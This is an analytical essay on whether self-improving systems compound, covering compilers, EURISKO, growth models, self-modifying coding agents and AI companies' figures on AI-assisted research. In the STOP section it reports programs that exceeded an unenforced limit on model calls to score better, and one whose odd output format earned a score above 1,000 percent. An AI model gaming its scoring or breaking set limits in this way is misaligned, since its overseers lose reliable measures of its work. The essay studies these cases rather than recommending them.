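Tim Tyler, a programmer, argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that people and their machines form a single system that has been improving itself for a long time, so it is a mistake to look at the machine alone. Compilers took over the writing of machine code, other programs rearrange and test source code, and programmers use all of these to write better tools. Tyler expects machines to take over the rest gradually, with people reviewing their work less and less often, so he doesn't expect a sudden speedup when people are no longer involved. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, he added that Intel's chips help Intel mainly indirectly, for example by helping outside programmers whose software Intel uses.

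The larger unit does get past the fixed point, because people keep writing new source code for compilers and use compilers to do it. Tyler goes further and argues that there would be no steady technological progress without self-improvement. The man with the bond is a counterexample, since his total earnings would rise every year on his salary alone, with no feedback. Similarly, developers who wrote new optimizations at a constant rate would improve their compiler every year, even if the better compiler didn't help them write the next one.

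The windfall test is more informative here than the record of progress. If developers again spend a tenth of their time waiting for the compiler, a machine ten times as fast cuts the time each improvement takes to 91 percent of what it was. The growth rate rises, as Tyler would expect, but only by about 10 percent, and further compiler speedups could raise it by at most about another 1 percent. On these assumptions, the loop exists but is much too weak to compound.

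Tyler could reply that compile time is only one of many links between programmers and their tools. A compiler that catches mistakes or supports a better language may save them far more time than a fast one. He is probably right, and the calculation leaves out those other links.

### EURISKO

A compiler's source code stays the same each time it compiles itself, so every round applies the same rules. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules, so it tried new ones.

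Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore mathematics. AM ran on heuristics for finding promising ideas. Some suggested topics, experiments and hypotheses, and others judged whether the results were useful or interesting. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM apparently reached its limit because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. At the time, having AM study heuristics as one more field seemed a simple remedy.

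The program EURISKO did this. Lenat (1983) describes its work in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional chips, and the discovery of heuristics for discovering heuristics. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and arrived at a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. Its best-known success was easily winning the 1981 tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The journalist George Johnson writes that it had designed its fleet by principles it discovered itself, "with some help" from Lenat.

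EURISKO therefore met the condition that an ordinary compiler fails to meet, because its improvements changed what it could produce. They could even change how it looked for more. It still ran out of improvements, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad heuristics.

Lenat and Brown blamed how the programs stored ideas. AM represented mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by changing small parts of the code. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one. Lisp is not closely related to heuristics, so the same small changes to a heuristic nearly always produced a useless rule. Lenat therefore designed a new language for EURISKO in which small changes were more likely to make sense. Haase, who later built his own discovery program, agreed. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he credits Lenat with finding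 that such programs need a close match between how they write ideas down and what the ideas mean.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. It made changes either blindly or by simple rules, so it searched slowly and its discoveries led to too few further discoveries. He again used the comparison to bonds, likening EURISKO's discoveries to a bond with a low interest rate.

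The two explanations are compatible, but Lenat and Brown's is more useful because it identifies a specific fault, which Lenat could test by changing the language. By his own account, EURISKO had produced nothing good in its first five years, before that change. The new language evidently helped, but the loop still stalled, so a poor match between code and ideas can't have been the only problem. Yudkowsky's explanation covers the rest, but it is hard to test, because one could say that any stalled program lacked insight. Lenat himself later concluded that programs like these stop making discoveries once they have used up the knowledge they start with. He spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge.

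Nobody seems to have counted how many useful heuristics each round of EURISKO produced, so we cannot estimate its feedback strength. Lenat's help would complicate any such count.

### Models with a threshold

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 and focused on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it applies its improved abilities to itself. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the number of neutrons rose with each pull on the control rod and then levelled off, much as the compiler's speed does. When k reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down.

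The number of neutrons doubled that slowly only because 0.6 percent of them came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The threshold determines whether growth continues, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI: the loop fizzles if k is below 1, grows much as the world economy does if k is slightly above 1, and explodes if k is far above 1. The loop can fizzle if returns rise only with the logarithm of the work invested. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base 10, the return is 3. Adding those 3 units to the work raises the return to 3.0013, and further rounds don't change the first four decimal places. The loop in an ordinary self-hosting compiler is weaker still, because k is zero after stage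 2.

Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is more likely for AI, but he concedes that the historical evidence is mixed. Exponential growth in investment has brought exponential gains in some fields but only steady gains in others, and he doubts that a single law covers them all.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that "gets better at getting better", so that each version is better than the last at improving the next. Much software improves itself only until the returns diminish. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, but designing a faster kind of memory would. An optimizer that works on its own source code falls short of this standard. In Yampolskiy's hypothetical example, it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and soon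 nothing. An ordinary compiler would gain nothing the second time.

He also reports a result by Mahoney about programs that rewrite themselves without outside input. The nth version contains at most about log n more bits of information than the first, because anyone with the first version and the number n could recreate it by running the process. After a million rounds, that is at most about 20 bits, and a compiler's later stages don't gain even that much. The result limits how much information such a program can contain but not how well it can perform, since working out the consequences of a little information can take enormous effort and be well worth it.

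Yampolskiy's own argument that self-improvement is impossible is weaker. He argues that if a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. That is true only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually", so the argument doesn't rule out a rewrite that cuts the time a program needs from a century to an hour.

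Philosopher Toby Ord's analysis in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) begins with an equation that economists often use. A is the system's ability, c is a constant, and r measures the returns:

```
dA/dt = c × A^r
```

If r is 0, ability (A) grows in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than that but more slowly than an exponential. If r is 1, the growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite time under the equation. Ord doesn't think anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the equation may still describe part of the process before some limit takes over.

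The value of r depends largely on who does the research. In the growth model Ord starts from, L is the number of researchers:

```
dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)
```

The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0, because new ideas become harder to find. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's model lacked terms like these. If the number of researchers is fixed, as with a compiler that has a fixed team of developers, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If the system does the research itself and each improvement increases its labour L in proportion to A, r becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth compounds if λ is at least as large as β. A faster compiler doesn't add compiler writers, so its r stays at 1 − β.

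Ord's main addition is the time each round takes, which he calls the generation time. Real feedback loops work in steps, so ability can reach infinity at a definite time only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on fit, because they add up to 2 years, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The gains only have to add up without limit, so gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough. A loop can therefore run away even if each round returns less than the last, as long as the rounds get shorter quickly enough. The condition that each round return at least as much as the last applies to loops whose rounds take a fixed time.

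The hundred-second compiler fails both of Ord's tests, because its rounds soon stop getting shorter and its gains after stage 2 are all zero.

| Model | What a compounding loop needs | A compiler that recompiles itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bond equation, dy/dt = F(y) | F(y) rises with y | F(y) is zero after stage 2 |
| Reinvested returns | k above 1 | k is zero, or below 1 if the optimizer searches until a time limit |
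| Recursive self-improvement | each version is better at improving the next | stage 2 is faster than stage 1 but makes the same choices |
| Growth equation | r of at least 1 | no growth by itself, and r = 1 − β with a fixed team |
| Steps in time | gains in proportion to ability, or rounds that keep getting shorter | no gains after stage 2, in rounds of fixed length |

Ord doubts that any real loop could shorten its rounds to zero. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that better software could plausibly make AI progress faster and faster without better hardware. Ord says part of the idea is that AI systems could shorten their successors' training, but he expects training times to reach a minimum eventually. Growth could then still be exponential, and very fast, until ability reached its own limit.

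He also warns against judging a loop by a short part of its history, because low returns at one level of ability can be followed by high returns at another. Yudkowsky's windfall test has the same weakness, since it measures the feedback only at the system's current level. This doesn't matter for an ordinary compiler, because once stage 3 is shown to equal stage 2, every later round will produce the same compiler.

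Some loops take only seconds per round, but Ord expects them to stall quickly because they change so little of the system. His example is an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around it while the AI model inside stays the same. He thinks the agent might make some improvements but is very unlikely to keep improving unless the model changes.

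## Do AI systems that work on their own development stall in the same way?

Researchers have built several agents of the kind Ord describes. These agents improve more than a self-compiling compiler because each round can change what they are able to do, but the unchanged model inside them limits how much they can improve. AI companies run a longer loop, in which today's models help develop their successors. The companies' own figures suggest that this makes research faster, but don't yet show that each gain leads to another at least as large.

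### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer is a close relative of the self-compiling compiler. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is a program too, so they gave it its own code:

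```
improver 1  =  improver 0, run on improver 0
improver 2  =  improver 1, run on improver 1
```

Unlike a compiler, the improver starts each round from the previous round's output, and it may change how the program behaves as long as the score goes up.

Each improver was scored on how well it improved programs for a test problem. In this problem, a hidden rule labels strings of ten bits by whether certain bits add up to an odd or an even number. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. The average score on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3 percent.

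Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five problems it had not met:

| Problem | Score with the original improver | Score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit problem without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
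| A text puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The loop therefore changed what the system could do, because GPT-4 wrote better search methods into the improver, such as keeping several good candidates instead of one. But the model that proposed these methods never changed, and the results with GPT-3.5 suggest that the model limited how far the system could improve. The loop also ran for too few rounds to show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on other programs isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

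The freedom to change behaviour also led to errors. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce a limit on calls to the model, programs that exceeded the limit scored better, so the loop kept them. Another program returned its answers in an unexpected format and was scored as more than 1,000 percent accurate.

### Eighty rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop for much longer. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for AI agents, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

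The starting agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the modified agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

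After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20 percent. SWE-bench uses bug reports from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the starting agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the modifications. This version improved in the early rounds, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving after that, which is good evidence of real feedback but doesn't show that the feedback was strong enough to compound. The full system could still have levelled off at a higher score, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

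They also put other models into the starting agent and the best agent:

| Model inside the agent | SWE-bench, starting agent | SWE-bench, best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor when run in the starting agent, but nearly ten points higher in the best one. The improved code helped o3-mini much less. The benefits of better code and a better model therefore depend on each other. A loop that improves only the code will sooner or later need a better model, which this system couldn't make. The researchers hope that future versions will rewrite their own training programs.

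Later systems loosen other restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, because the agent that programs best may not be the best at making improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change its rules for choosing agents or keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself and has improved in more than one field. EURISKO took a similar step beyond AM and still ran out of improvements.

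### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, the coding agent behind Magellan, has helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose programs, scores the programs automatically, and bases further proposals on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The routine became 23 percent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent.

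A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of total training time, the routine had accounted for about 5 percent of it, so even making the routine infinitely fast would have saved only that 5 percent. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact, so this routine was presumably one of the better targets.

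Training that takes 1 percent less time produces the same model sooner, just as stage 2 of a compiler produces the same code sooner than stage 1. The next Gemini is better only if Google uses the saved time for more training or more experiments. Google can do that because computing power is one of the limits on AI development. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide. But these are one-time gains. The scheduling rule had been in use for over a year, and the share it recovered stayed at 0.7 percent throughout.

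AlphaEvolve could have a larger effect by saving engineers' time, since it cut the work of tuning such a routine from weeks to days. According to daily.dev, Google now uses it routinely in production, including for the circuits of its next generation of AI chips. Google DeepMind's announcement gives only one saving. To tell whether the loop through Gemini is getting stronger, we would need a series of such savings, and we would have to separate the share that came from better Gemini models from the share that came from people choosing new targets.

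### Pace and acceleration

Performance means speed for a compiler and the latest model's capabilities for an AI company. Research productivity helps determine how fast those capabilities improve, so a lasting increase in productivity speeds up progress even if it happens only once. Progress compounds only if the better models then raise productivity again by enough.

Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year on some scale. AI tools then double the pace. In one case it stays there, and in the other it rises by a further 20 percent each year:

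| Year with AI tools | Points gained, pace doubles once | Points gained, pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 20 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 34.6 |

After one year the two companies look the same, and after two they differ by only 4 points out of more than 40, which the noise in real measurements could hide. New ideas also become harder to find, so a company may need rising productivity just to maintain its pace. Heavy use of AI coding agents is only one or two years old, so the two cases are very hard to tell apart.

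### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's part in AI research, all of them self-reported. Most come from its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. The last row below comes from an index the company introduced in September, as described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
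| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 = 1 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' output with AI, as a multiple of output without it | not given | 4, March 2026 |
| Speedup Claude finds in a small training program | about 3×, May 2025 | about 52×, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of engineers' work. Suppose they spend a quarter of their time on it, and Claude makes that part eight times as fast. A 100-hour project then takes 75 + 25/8, or about 78 hours, so the engineers work only 1.28 times as fast.

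The fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 research staff who estimated their own output. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already criticised the company's use of such surveys. It found that the one in the February risk report provided little evidence, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers, among other reasons. METR also thought the report had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

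By August, Anthropic's judgement of its overall pace was more cautious than its researchers' estimates of their output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Both could be right, because a researcher may produce four times as much analysis and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

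The September index measures who does the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It collaborates or leads in more than 90 percent of the work and is fully autonomous in none of it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, Claude leads a quarter of the work, up from 1 percent in March. That share rose quickly, but it can't exceed 100 percent, and a task that Claude leads doesn't necessarily finish sooner.

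A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how much more research they did as a result.

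### Has AI reached the limiting input?

When coding gets faster, another step in development soon becomes the bottleneck. At Anthropic, Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, and the company then had Claude review the changes as well. In a test on past changes, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. A faster compiler can't take over the next slow step in this way.

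The hardest input to replace may be judgement about what to try next. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The results show that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it matches a good researcher's.

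Claude made the training program 52 times as fast, which seems to be evidence that AI can supply new ideas too. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so comparing speedups between models is more informative than any single figure.

A test by METR shows how much the starting point matters. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public effort to train a small language model in as little time as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1 percent improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version from March 2026 and allowed each to spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

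A fourfold speedup equals about 139 successive gains of 1 percent. A skilled person can achieve that speedup in Anthropic's program within a working day, but at the speedrun's rate it would take more than 2,200 hours. The comparison is rough because the programs differ, but it suggests that success on an inefficient program is a poor guide to progress on one that experts have already improved. Companies' real training programs are closer to the second kind.

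In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI system that works on its own development to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, which leaves less for the next robot unless it can reach higher. The returns from later rounds of development therefore depend on whether models improve faster than the easy gains run out.

### An estimate of the feedback

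In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

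Their condition has three factors:

```
return to research
  × research productivity added per unit of AI capability
  × AI capability added per unit of algorithmic efficiency   >  1
```

Algorithmic efficiency is high if it takes little computing power to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the growth of this efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, since efficiency and effort both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

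They estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, each point added about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the threshold, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

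AlphaEvolve saved Google 1 percent of training time. If Google used that time for more training, the gain would be worth about 0.065 of a point on the index. At 9 percent a point, research would become a little under 0.6 percent more productive, which would eventually add about the same percentage to algorithmic efficiency. The feedback strength k is therefore a little below 0.6.

A feedback loop of this strength stalls on its own, but AI companies keep adding people and chips. If research inputs grow steadily and each training run uses the same amount of computing, a k of 0.56 would make algorithmic efficiency grow 1 / (1 − k), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without feedback. The growth rate would then stay constant, but an observer who saw progress double in speed could easily mistake the speedup for the start of an explosion.

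The estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the threshold moves a long way if their other assumptions stay the same:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times, the value they use | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

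With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. That figure is also an average over 16 points, and according to the paper, the return seems to have been rising. If researchers gained all of their fourfold speedup over the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 percent, above the 15 percent threshold. But if Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast in August, the average is below 4.5 percent.

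The loop could also cross the threshold and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". This can happen if AI improves only some parts of training and the others become the limit, or if a part is already close to its ceiling. A routine that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Computing power for experiments could also run short. Many past algorithmic advances worked best in large training runs, so better algorithms may be of little use without more chips. The models might also improve mainly at tasks a machine can check, such as speeding up code, while other abilities lag.

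In a July note on the work published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The view that acceleration has already begun

Anthropic believes that progress is already accelerating. It wrote in its September report that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves" (quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Its June article goes further, arguing that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies "compounding acceleration". On that reading, Claude never learns to choose good research directions. People spend their time setting direction, which is a few percent of the work, Claude does the rest, and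 each researcher steers far more work than before.

This argument supports a faster pace but not a compounding one. Suppose people continue to do 5 percent of the original work at their old speed, and everything else takes no time. The same staff could then work 20 times as fast, but further improvements in Claude would not speed them up any more. To get past that limit, Claude would have to take over some of the remaining 5 percent, and on the conservative reading it doesn't.

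Anthropic also cites the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It says this length used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. That is evidence of a higher rate, but the company's own examples don't tie the increase to Claude's work on Claude:

| Date | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes |
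| A year later | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 1.5 hours |
| Another year later | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so the faster growth came before Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code. Three models are weak evidence, and eightfold growth in a year is still very fast, but these examples don't show growth speeding up once Claude was writing much of the code. Staff numbers at the leading companies have doubled or tripled each year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so progress could have accelerated without any feedback from AI.

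To separate these causes, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how much they spend on people, experiments and AI agents. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises research productivity. For example, a company could give similar teams the same computing power but successive models. If each additional point on the capabilities index made research 5 percent more productive, AI would be speeding up progress without sustaining an acceleration. If the gain per point rose from 5 percent to 10 and then to 20, the loop would have passed the estimated threshold, at least for a time.
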